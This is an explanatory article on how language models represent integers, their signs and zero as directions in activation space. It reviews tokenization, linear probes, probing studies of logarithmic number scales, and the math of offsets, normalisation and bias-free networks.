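# How neural networks represent integers and their signs as linear directions

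## Numbers, vectors and directions inside a network

An artificial neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose constants come from training. Each stage produces a list of numbers, called activations. If the input mentions the integer 7, the list contains any information the network retains about that 7, mixed with information about the rest of the input. In a large language model, the list usually has several thousand entries, and none of them need equal 7.

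Interpretability researchers study how the list of numbers representing an integer inside a trained network changes when the integer changes. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so the integers together trace out a shape. The simplest possibility is a straight line with the integers evenly spaced in order, in which case the list would shift by the same amount at each step from 1 to 2 to 3. Negative numbers might lie on the far side of zero or somewhere else.

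### How a tokenizer cuts a number

A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and passes the language model each token's identifier, which is its position in the vocabulary. Model families split numbers differently. Llama-3 models have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, which is why *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses them to study arithmetic. Gemma and Qwen models have one token per digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) gives the example of 147 + 255, which is three tokens in Llama-3 (147, the plus sign and 255) and seven in Gemma. Tokenization can also change within a family, as early Llama models used one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

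Llama 3.1 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left (*IGC*, 2025), so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 counts ten-thousands in 1234567 but thousands in 123456, which means a token's place value depends on how many digits come after it. Token counts from two Claude models fit the same scheme. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), the count rises at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and at every third digit after that, up to the fortieth.

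In Qwen and Gemma, which tokenize numbers digit by digit, the steps from 9 to 10 and from 99 to 100 each add a token, while Llama-3 uses one token for each of these numbers (*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, 2026). A jump in the activations between 9 and 10 therefore means less in Qwen than in Llama-3, because the extra token alone could produce it.

The minus sign is usually a separate token, in which case no vocabulary entry stands for −7. The network receives a minus sign followed by the same 7 it would receive in "7 apples", and only later computation can combine the two.

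Tokenization affects which models researchers choose. *All for One* (2025) names its dependence on one token per number as its biggest limitation, and describes this assumption as common in work on arithmetic. Researchers know where to look for the whole integer when it is a single token, but a model that uses one token per digit would have to assemble the value of 147 across three positions, and it may not do so.

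### From a token to a vector and back

The first thing a language model does with a token is look it up. It stores an embedding matrix E with one row per vocabulary entry, and for token i it takes row i. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, works through the algebra. Taking row i gives the same result as multiplying E by a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in place i. The lookup is therefore linear in the one-hot vector, but that does not make it linear in the integer. For that, every row would have to satisfy

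E_i = i v

for one fixed vector v, and any table whose second row is not twice its first breaks the rule. If each row has the form E_i = i v + b, with the same constant vector b throughout, the table is affine in the integer. (Here i is the integer that the token spells; the token's identifier is an arbitrary label, and the identifier of "7" need not be 7.)

One-hot vectors do not add like integers either. The code for 1 plus the code for 2 is a list with two 1s in it, which is not the code for any integer. An embedding table therefore starts with nothing that places 8 between 7 and 9, and any such order comes from training. Quigley also shows that adding a bias, meaning a constant vector, to the lookup is the same as adding that vector to every row of the table, so a network can learn an offset in its embeddings without any extra components.

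The row that the network picks out becomes the first activation vector at that token's position. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes it through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. The running total is the residual stream, and h will stand for its value at one layer and one token position. The updates come from two kinds of component. Attention brings in information from other positions, which is how a minus sign can affect the vector at the 7 after it. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. In its simplest form it computes

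ReLU(W h + c), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x) for each entry,

and a second matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. ReLU keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some such bend, stacked layers would collapse into a single affine map. With it, two units suffice to strip an integer of its sign, since |n| = ReLU(n) + ReLU(−n). Many recent models use smoother functions in the same role.

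Most transformers apply layer normalisation to h before passing it to a component. This subtracts the average of the entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result by learned constants. Llama models skip the subtraction. Either way, doubling h leaves the output almost unchanged, so the vector's length is poorly suited to encoding an integer's size.

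The stack ends with the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. The dot product of u_t with the final, normalised activation vector h is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For Llama-3 to answer "4", its final vector must have a larger dot product with the unembedding vector for 4 than with the vector for any other token, including words and the other 999 single-token integers.

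### Directions and linear probes

A direction is a fixed vector v in the space of activations, and moving along it means adding multiples of v to h. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining a few directions; two directions that are not parallel span a plane. A direction need not line up with any single entry of h. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a thought experiment about word embeddings. If an invertible matrix is applied to all the embedding vectors and undone in the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, although every entry has changed. They say the same applies to the residual stream, which is why researchers look for directions there rather than inspecting individual entries.

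A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(kx) = k f(x), so f(0) = 0. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. In much of the literature, "linear" covers both. This loose usage is harmless for most properties, but it matters when one of the values is zero.

The standard tool for finding a number in activations is the linear probe:

n̂ = w · h + c

Here n̂ is the estimate of the integer, w is a vector of weights and c is a single number, the intercept. The researcher runs the network on many inputs whose integers are known, records h each time, and chooses w and c to make the squared errors small. The researcher then tests whether the formula generalises to inputs held back from the fitting. Probing for the sign is much less demanding, because w · h + c only has to fall on the correct side of zero. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction for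 yes-or-no properties in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. A property is linearly separable if some plane divides the yes cases from the no cases, however thin the gap. Their stricter definition requires the readout to be within a small error ε of the true value on every input. They prove that later layers can reliably combine properties that meet the stricter definition, but this guarantee does not cover properties that are only separable. Meeting either definition does not establish that the network uses what the probe reads.

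The vector w can differ from the direction in which the network stores the integer. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give each property a representation vector, which the network adds to h in proportion to the property's value, and a probe vector, which is used to read the value back. To read one property with little interference from the others, its probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to their representation vectors, but it does not have to be parallel to its own representation vector.

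### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks store properties as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. The phrase is older than the field. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to a 1976 paper in cognitive science on whether people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. Its modern use follows Elhage and colleagues, who called a representation linear if each feature f_i has its own direction W_i and the activation vector is the sum

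x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + ...

where x_i is the value of feature i. A feature is, loosely, any property of the input that the network keeps track of. Part of their argument is about convenience: each layer begins with a linear map, so a feature stored along a direction is available to the next layer in one step.

Chris Olah, one of the authors of that definition, later called it confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in a note from July of that year, he separated two claims that it had run together. One is that features are one-dimensional, so that a single number along a single direction captures each of them. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which for Olah means two things:

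- Composition as addition: when two features are present, their vectors add.
- Intensity as scaling: a feature that is present more strongly has the same vector, multiplied by a larger number.

Olah regards the second claim, that features add and scale, as much the deeper one. He thinks most methods would need only small changes if features had several dimensions, but that the field would have to start over if features did not add and scale. A circular feature can satisfy this claim, because each point on the circle can be scaled along its own ray from the centre and the whole circle can be added to other features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept the distinction. Their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describes circular features for weekdays and months, which prompted Olah's note. The note is informal and Olah doubts that his definitions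 will last, but they are the clearest available.

Integers fit the scaling criterion awkwardly because it is not obvious what the intensity of a 5 would be. If the integer itself is the intensity, then 5 is five times as much of something as 1, and 0 is none of it. Engels and colleagues use integer value as their standard example of a one-dimensional feature, and their formula sets a feature to zero wherever it does not apply. An input of 0 therefore contributes the same thing as an input with no number. Olah notes that a bias can shift the zero point for all features, but a shift shared by every input would still not distinguish these two cases. That would require a constant added only when the input contains a number.

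On a different reading, each integer is a separate item that is either present or absent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call the two options value-coding and presence-coding features. A value-coding feature is a real number that a linear function with an intercept can recover. A presence-coding feature is a label, such as "this token is the word cat", that a linear classifier can pick out, and neighbouring labels need not lie near one another. A network could hold 1,000 presence-coding features for the integers from 0 to 999 and have no number line. Whether a network does this is an empirical question, and Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

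### The integers from −3 to 3 in two dimensions

For example, an activation vector with two entries could represent each integer n as n v, where v = (2, 1) is the direction, or as n v + b, where b = (1, 3) is an offset.

| n | n v | n v + b |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (−6, −3) | (−5, 0) |
| −2 | (−4, −2) | (−3, 1) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (5, 5) |
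| 3 | (6, 3) | (7, 6) |

In both columns, the vectors lie on a straight line, and increasing the integer by one adds (2, 1). Only the first column is strictly linear. Its vectors for 1 and 2 sum to (6, 3), which is its vector for 3. In the second column, they sum to (8, 9), which differs from the vector for 3, (7, 6), by b. The first column also represents zero as the origin, the same vector as when the network has written nothing.

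A probe with w = (0.4, 0.2) and no intercept reads the first column perfectly. On the second column, the same w gives answers that are 1 too high, which an intercept of −1 corrects. But w = (0.6, −0.2) reads the second column without an intercept because it is perpendicular to b. It also reads the first column even though it is not parallel to v, which is a small example of how probe vectors differ from representation vectors.

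The columns also differ after normalisation, which divides each vector by its length. The vectors for 1, 2 and 3 in the first column all become the same point, roughly (0.89, 0.45), while those in the second remain distinct.

In both layouts, v is a magnitude direction, along which activations move steadily as the integer grows, and it also separates negative integers from positive ones. A network could instead store |n| in one entry and the sign in the other, so that −3 sits at (3, −1), 3 at (3, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). The second entry is then a sign direction that does not depend on size. No linear probe can recover n from this layout, because n rises with |n| for positive integers and falls with it for negative ones. The best least-squares probe outputs −2 for every negative integer in the range and 2 for every positive one. It accounts for 86 percent of the variance in n, even though its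 output is the same for 1 as for 3.

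## How the size of an integer is laid out along a direction

To look for a magnitude direction, researchers fit a linear probe that predicts each integer n, or its logarithm, from the activation vector at the integer's last token. They fit a separate probe for each layer and compare the scores to find where size can be predicted most accurately. The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains on held-out inputs. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe has about 4,000 weights, one for each entry in the activation vector. Researchers usually fit it by ridge regression, which penalises large weights to reduce overfitting.

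The meaning of a good probe score depends on the target. A probe for n tests whether integers are evenly spaced along a direction, so that the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 100 to 101. A probe for log n tests whether equal ratios take up equal lengths, so that the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000.

### Llama-2 and Mistral on addition questions

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, probed Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on 9,000 questions asking for the sum of two numbers of equal length, with 1,000 questions for each length from 2 to 10 digits. The probes read each of the two numbers at its last digit and the model's own answer at the last token of the question. Each probe predicted the base-2 logarithm of its number, because regression on raw values from 10 to nearly 10 billion is unstable.

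R² was high at every layer and dipped slightly towards the last layers. In Llama-2-7B, the linear probe's predictions at the first layer fell into flat bands, one for each number of digits. At layer 10 they were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they were noisier. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate. A more powerful probe, a two-layer network with 256 hidden units, had no clear advantage over the linear one. This is their main reason for calling the encoding linear or nearly linear.

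A high R² is easy to get on this data, though, because the number of digits alone accounts for about 99 percent of the variance in log₂ n if the numbers of each length are spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues also report a stricter score, the share of numbers that the probe recovers to within 1 percent. It stayed below one half at every layer of all three models. But the probes captured more than length, since control probes fitted to random numbers with the same number of digits as the real ones did clearly worse.

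The same study provides evidence on whether a model that uses one token per digit assembles the whole integer. For 8-digit numbers, Zhu and colleagues fitted probes at each digit to predict the value of the digits read so far, which is 123 at the third digit of 12345678. The probes recovered this running value at every position, although the share of predictions within 1 percent of the correct value fell as the number got longer. Accuracy fell less for Mistral-7B than for the Llama-2 models.

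### One size in two notations

A direction that represents size should give the same value for 570 and 5.7 × 10². Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested this on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used questions about which of two numbers is larger, with one number in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation. The numbers had 2 to 9 digits. At the best layer of Mistral-7B, a single probe fitted to both notations predicted log₂ n with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3 percent.

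The error is the more informative of these two figures. A probe with access only to the number of digits and the first digit could reach an R² of 0.9997 on numbers of this kind, with a median error of nearly 5 percent. It could do this without a number line, by adding up a handful of yes-or-no features such as "the first digit is 5" to approximate a logarithm. An error of 2.3 percent requires finer information than the first digit provides, but that information could still come from digit features.

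Probes transferred poorly between the notations. The probe fitted to ordinary notation scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and the one fitted to scientific notation scored 0.34 on ordinary notation. The mixed probe could still succeed because a probe vector need not be parallel to the direction it reads. If the model represents size along v₁ for one notation and v₂ for the other, a single probe vector w can read both if it has the same nonzero dot product with each. The two notations might also share a direction but differ by an offset, in which case a probe fitted to one would be wrong by a constant on the other. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports something like this second arrangement in Qwen2.5-Math, where digits and English number words have the same order and nearly parallel layouts.

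Yuchi and colleagues also fitted probes to numbers in arXiv papers, where the best R² for Mistral-7B was 0.51, with a median error of 19 percent. They suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may keep in different subspaces. The small sample could also be part of the explanation, since they had 4,000 training examples for about as many weights. Their search patterns picked out decimals and scientific notation rather than plain integers, so the result is little evidence about integers. It does show how much the near-perfect score depended on a fixed question format.

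A second kind of probe, placed at the end of the question, predicted only which number was larger, and was right 93.5 to 98.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. The models' own answers, after one worked example, were right 50 to 70 percent of the time. When the numbers differed by less than about 15 percent, comparing the two estimated sizes was no better than chance. The second probe was much more accurate on such close pairs in four of the seven models, so comparing the estimates would not explain its accuracy in every model.

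The probe was much more accurate than the models' own answers, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled comparisons and the models were given only one. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, which was the correct answer in the example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the order in the example, Llama-2 switched to naming the first. More examples helped every model. Fine-tuning on the task raised average accuracy from 57 to 92 percent, and adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 95 percent.

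### Is the ruler even or logarithmic?

Researchers disagree about how the numbers are spaced, partly because of the word "linear". Zhu and colleagues used probes to predict log₂ n and did not compare this target with n. They claimed that a linear function can read the value out, but they are usually cited for an evenly spaced number line. If anything, their result favours a logarithmic scale, because a single evenly spaced direction could account for only about 30 percent of the variance in log₂ n over numbers of 2 to 10 digits.

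AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing directly. They gave each model a few lines of the form "a=a" with random numbers, followed by the number of interest and an equals sign, and recorded the activations at that sign. The integers came in clusters, from 1 to 20 and then around 100, 1,000 and further powers of ten. After projecting the activations onto one direction, the researchers averaged each cluster's position and fitted the gaps between neighbouring clusters to

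gap_i ≈ α βⁱ

A linear scale gives β = 10, since each gap is ten times the last. A logarithmic scale gives equal gaps, so β = 1. Values below 1 mean the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

They chose the direction in two ways. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the integers' values. Partial least squares, or PLS, a kind of linear probe, finds the direction along which the activations vary most strongly together with n. For each method, they reported the layer where it worked best. In the table, "order" is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the projection puts all the integers in the right order.

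| Model | PCA layer | PCA order | PCA β | PLS layer | PLS R² | PLS β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 17 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.71 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 7 | 0.81 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.14 | 4 | 0.73 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 6 | 0.68 | 1.93 |

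With PCA, the spacing in every model is close to logarithmic or more compressed, but the value for Llama-3.1-8B means little because its main axis does not put the integers in order. With PLS, the spacing is wider in every model, and in Mistral-7B it is compatible with even spacing, although the standard deviation there is 8.28. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that PLS distorts the spacing by pulling the projection towards its target, whereas PCA preserves it.

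The table can also be read as showing that spacing depends on the direction measured. If a vector had log n in one entry and n/1000 in another, a researcher would find logarithmic spacing along the first entry's direction and linear spacing along the second's. A model whose numbers lie on a curve through several dimensions therefore need not have a single spacing.

As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with random letter strings of matching lengths, treating each string as a number in base 26. In Pythia-2.8B, the strings gave an order of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers did, though the main direction accounted for only half as much of the variance. Length alone may therefore explain much of the compression in that model. It does not seem to in Llama-2-7B, where the order for letter strings was only 0.45.

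### Distances between numbers

Comparing distances between whole activation vectors avoids the need to choose a direction. Cacioli (2026) did this in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. Weber's law, from psychology, holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the quantity itself, as one would expect of a logarithmic scale. Cacioli placed 26 values from 1 to 1,000 in five short sentences, averaged the activations for each value, and computed the distances between all 325 pairs. He then tested whether |n₁ − n₂| or |log n₁ − log n₂| better predicted these distances.

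The logarithm fit best at all 16 of the later layers in both main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At the best layers in Llama, log distance accounted for 83 to 88 percent of the variance and plain distance for 14 to 32 percent. The logarithm also fit best in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, though less closely. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, it fit at least as well as in the instruction-tuned model, so the pattern must come from pretraining.

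Cacioli checked whether the number of digits was responsible by splitting the variance between it and the logarithm of the size. Log size explained 55 to 63 percent and digit count 8 to 15 percent. Nouns matched to the numbers in frequency showed no comparable structure. This is the most careful of the spacing studies because he registered his hypotheses before collecting data, although it is a preprint by one independent researcher. He acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a logarithm from any other smooth compression.

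There is similar evidence for numbers with units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. In preliminary experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers could decode the difference between two quantities much better on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.

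The leading explanation for the nearly logarithmic scale is that small numbers are far more common in text. Cacioli found that the frequency of an integer n fell roughly as n^−0.77 among six million integers from web documents. According to theories of efficient coding, a nearly logarithmic scale is best for a system with limited capacity that sees such a distribution. The evidence in language models is correlational so far, because none of these studies changed the frequencies and retrained a model. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues go further in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* by comparing integer counts from four training corpora with the geometry of nine models.

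Frequency also seems to affect how much the vectors for one number scatter between contexts. People's estimates of a quantity scatter more as the quantity grows. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) reports the reverse in three language models. In the base Llama-3-8B, the scatter along the magnitude direction shrinks roughly as n^−0.17. This does little to help the model separate neighbouring large integers, because over a thousandfold increase in n the scatter falls to about a third, while the step from one integer to the next on a logarithmic scale shrinks almost 700-fold.

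The layout probably also includes more than a magnitude direction, since *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) finds sinusoidal structure shared between models.

### Why a linear probe accepts a curved scale

AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli both point out that a logarithm looks straight over a short stretch. Suppose a network writes log n along one direction and stores nothing else about the number. A probe for n can then return only

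n̂ = a log n + c

with the best available a and c. Its success depends on the range of integers in the experiment:

| Integers | R² for n | Estimate for the smallest | Estimate for the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.99 | 469 | 973 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.93 | −112 | 866 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.76 | −1,013 | 755 |

If integers are spaced exactly logarithmically along a direction, the steps between consecutive integers shrink only by half from 500 to 1,000, and a straight line follows the curve to within about 30. The R² of 0.99 would look like strong support for even spacing. From 1 to 1,000, the steps shrink almost 700-fold and the probe's estimates are absurd at the low end, but an R² of 0.76 might still pass for a noisy linear encoding. A real probe can do better than this because it can also use other directions in which the numbers vary.

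A linear layout can also be mistaken for a logarithmic one. With a single coordinate, R² stays the same if the target and the coordinate are swapped, so a probe for log n would score 0.99 if the integers from 500 to 1,000 were evenly spaced along the direction. To tell the scales apart, an experiment has to cover a wide range and fit both targets. Cacioli's experiment does both, using distances instead of probes.

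### Numbers that look alike

Integers that are close in value often share digits, so the activations for 570 and 571 could be close because the numbers are nearly equal or because the strings differ in one character. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, separated these two explanations using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The edit distance from 100 to 200 is 1, and from 199 to 200 it is 3.

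In one study, six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. On average, a logarithmic measure of numerical distance accounted for 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, and edit distance between their digit strings accounted for 21 percent. Together they accounted for 73 percent. Replacing the logarithmic measure with plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57 percent. Writing the numbers as int(570) or str(570), as a programmer would to mark them as integers or text, made the ratings depend more on value or more on spelling, but both still had an effect.

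The ratings measure behaviour, so Marjieh and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations at the end of the question. At layer 25, the outputs of a probe trained to predict logarithmic distance had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the correlation with edit distance is unavoidable because the two distances overlap, which is why the 61 and 21 percent above combine to 73 percent rather than 82. But the map of the probe's outputs also had stripes where numbers share digits, which a pure measure of size would not produce.

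The mixture can lead to mistakes. In one task, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, had a concentration closest to 785. The right answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On three-digit problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B made the digit-matching error 37 percent of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

This confound weakens the other studies to different degrees. Cacioli's split controls for the number of digits but not for shared digits. Zhu and colleagues' control number had the right length but random digits, so it cannot distinguish a probe that reads size from one that reads the leading digits. The evidence for an ordered, compressed layout is good in the models tested, but neighbouring integers are close together partly because they share digits.

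### What a logarithmic scale does with zero

Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so a logarithmic scale has no position for them. As a positive n approaches zero, log n falls without limit. Negative positions on the scale represent numbers between 0 and 1. On a log₂ scale, for example, −3 represents 1/8, so it cannot also represent −8. Sasaki and colleagues' quantities went down to 0.001, so some of them have negative logarithms.

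The experiments largely avoided zero and negative numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues started at 1, as did Cacioli, and Zhu and colleagues started at 10 in their addition questions. Zhu and colleagues also used subtraction questions, but they always made the first number larger, so no answer was negative. Yuchi and colleagues used synthetic numbers with at least two digits, and their search of arXiv papers ignored any minus sign in front of a number. Sasaki and colleagues used only positive quantities. Marjieh and colleagues included zero but no negative numbers.

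To include zero, Marjieh and colleagues added 0.0001 to every number before taking the logarithm. Their distance was

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log(x + 0.0001) − log(y + 0.0001)|)

With this constant, zero lands at about −9.2 on the logarithmic scale, 1 at 0 and 999 at 6.9, so zero is further from 1 than 999 is. Adding 1 instead would put zero 0.69 below 1, not much more than the 0.41 between 1 and 2. Zero's position depends entirely on the constant, and because zero was only one of 1,000 integers, a good overall fit is almost no evidence about whether the constant was right.

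A scale that covers all the integers could have the form

s(n) = sign(n) log(1 + |n|)

where sign(n) is −1, 0 or 1. It gives 0 for zero, ±0.69 for ±1, ±2.40 for ±10 and ±4.62 for ±100. The integers stay in order along one direction, with the longest steps on either side of zero, and for large positive n it is almost the same as log n. The alternative is to keep the logarithm for |n| alone and store the sign along a separate direction, with some further arrangement for zero.

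An experiment could distinguish these two layouts by measuring the distance between the vectors for n and −n. On the single scale this distance is 2 log(1 + n), which grows from 1.4 for 1 and −1 to 9.2 for 100 and −100. With a separate sign direction that does not depend on size, the distance would be the same for every pair. Since s(0) = 0, the single scale also represents zero the same way as no number at all, a weakness it shares with any strictly linear code.

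## Zero and the constant offset that sets it apart

If a network stores an integer n as the vector n v, storing zero doesn't change the activations. A constant offset can solve this fully or partly, depending on when the network adds it and which direction it points.

### Zero and no number at all

Suppose the rest of the input contributes a vector r to the activations, and a number n, if there is one, adds n v:

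h = r + n v

For n = 0 this gives h = r, the same as for an input without a number. Later layers must therefore produce the same output in both cases, no matter how many or how non-linear they are. A probe's intercept does not help distinguish the cases because, as Hänni and colleagues note, it is equivalent to an activation with the same value on every input.

Text models partly avoid the problem, because the token "0" has its own row in the embedding table and that row need not be the zero vector. The problem is greater for numbers that the network computes. If a layer writes the result of a subtraction along v, it adds 3v for 7 − 4 and nothing for 7 − 7. The component along v is therefore the same whether the answer is zero or no layer has done the subtraction yet.

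The repair is to add an offset b whenever there is a number:

h = r + s (n v + b), where s = 1 if a number is present and 0 if not

Zero now gives r + b, while the absence of a number still gives r. If b is not parallel to v, and r does not interfere, the dot product with one vector w can give the value (w · v = 1 and w · b = 0), and the dot product with another vector p can show whether a number is present (p · v = 0 and p · b = 1). In the earlier two-dimensional example, with v = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3), the dot product with p = (−0.2, 0.4) is 1 for every integer and 0 for the origin.

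An offset parallel to v is less useful. If b = c v, the number's contribution is (n + c) v, so every integer shifts by the same amount along v. With c = 1, the integer −1 contributes the zero vector, the same as "no number". This is harmless for counts, which are never negative. With c = 1/2, no integer coincides with "no number", but "no number" lies between −1 and 0, so no single threshold can separate it from the integers on both sides.

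In the terminology of Olah's note for Anthropic, a number with an offset consists of two features. The feature along b has intensity 1 whenever a number is present, and the feature along v encodes the value.

### Several numbers in one vector

A vector may have to hold several variables, any of which may be absent. With k variables, the natural extension is

h = Σ s_i (x_i v_i + b_i)

where x_i is the value of variable i, and s_i is 1 if it is present and 0 if not. To read every value and every presence exactly with linear functions, all 2k vectors v_1, ..., v_k, b_1, ..., b_k must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. This is ordinary linear algebra and not a finding about trained networks.

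To see that the condition is necessary, let p be a vector whose dot product with h is always s_1. If only variable 1 is present, p · h must equal 1 whatever the value of x_1, so p · v_1 = 0 and p · b_1 = 1. If only some other variable is present, p · h must equal 0 whatever its value, so p is perpendicular to both of that variable's vectors. If b_1 were a linear combination of the other vectors, p · b_1 would therefore be 0, not 1. The same argument works for the values. The condition is also sufficient, because for each member of a linearly independent set there is a vector whose dot product is 1 with that member and 0 with the rest. An exact code for k optional variables therefore needs at least 2k dimensions.

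A single shared offset b would save dimensions, but its coefficient gives only the number of variables present. With two variables x and y, h = b both when x is 0 and y is absent and when x is absent and y is 0. The ambiguity is limited to zeros. If x is 3 and y is absent, h = 3v_1 + b, and we can recover both facts.

If every variable is always present, the offsets add up to the same constant on every input and the network can drop them. The zero vector then always means that all the variables are 0, and k independent vectors are enough.

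Networks can also read features approximately rather than exactly. Garg and colleagues consider m features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are non-zero on any input. They prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature linearly to within a fixed error ε, and that this is close to the minimum. Non-linear decoding would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions. If each of m optional variables has one feature for its value and one for its presence, and k variables are present, then up to 2k of the 2m features are active. This roughly quadruples the bound for linear reading, whereas adding offsets to an exact code only doubles the number of dimensions it needs.

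Reading an integer's value requires a much smaller error than reading whether a feature is present. Presence can still be read with an error just under 0.5. For integers up to 1,000, scaled to fit between −1 and 1, the error must be below 0.0005 for the estimate to round to the right integer. The number of dimensions needed grows as the allowed error ε shrinks.

### Normalisation turns size into an angle

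If the integer n is represented as h = n v, normalisation divides h by a measure of its length, so for nonzero n the result depends only on the sign of n. When n is zero, h is the zero vector, which has no direction. In practice it stays at zero after normalisation because implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor.

With an offset b perpendicular to v, the size survives as an angle. The vector n v + b makes an angle θ with b, where

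θ = arctan(n |v| / |b|)

and the normalised vector's component along v is sin θ. Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023), in *xVal*, derive the case in which both vectors have length 1. The component is then x/√(1 + x²) for a value x. Other lengths only rescale x. For |b| = 10|v| the results are:

| n | Angle θ | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 1 | 5.71° | 0.0995 |
| 10 | 45° | 0.7071 |
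| 100 | 84.29° | 0.9950 |
| 101 | 84.35° | 0.9951 |

The step from 0 to 1 is about 100 times as large as the step from 100 to 101. If ρ = |b|/|v|, the step near n is roughly ρ/(ρ² + n²) radians. For large n it shrinks as 1/n², so this scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one, where steps shrink as 1/n.

A longer offset widens the angles between large consecutive integers and narrows those between small ones. With |b| = 100|v|, the step from 100 to 101 grows to 0.29°, but the step from 0 to 1 falls to 0.57°. The integers stay in the same order whatever the length of b, and the ratio of the components along v and b still gives n, although computing a ratio is not a linear readout.

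Any part of h that stays fixed as n changes and is not parallel to v can serve as the offset that preserves size in this way, even if it does not belong to the number. This requirement is weaker than the one for distinguishing zero from no number.

### A network without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, a zero input stays zero at every layer, because any weight matrix maps the zero vector to zero and ReLU leaves zero unchanged. All the logits are therefore 0, and if the vocabulary is the integers from 0 to 999, softmax gives each integer a probability of 0.001.

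*Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proves that image classifiers without bias terms give every class the same probability when all the pixels are zero. It also proves that multiplying the input by a positive number s multiplies all the logits by s, so the largest logit stays the largest and the predicted class does not change.

Their result has a drastic consequence for integers encoded as n v. If f is the function from input to logits, then

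f(n v) = n f(v) and f(−n v) = n f(−v) for positive n

A bias-free network can therefore give only one answer for all positive integers and one for all negative integers, and its outputs tie at zero. It cannot label 3 as odd and 4 as even, however wide or deep it is.

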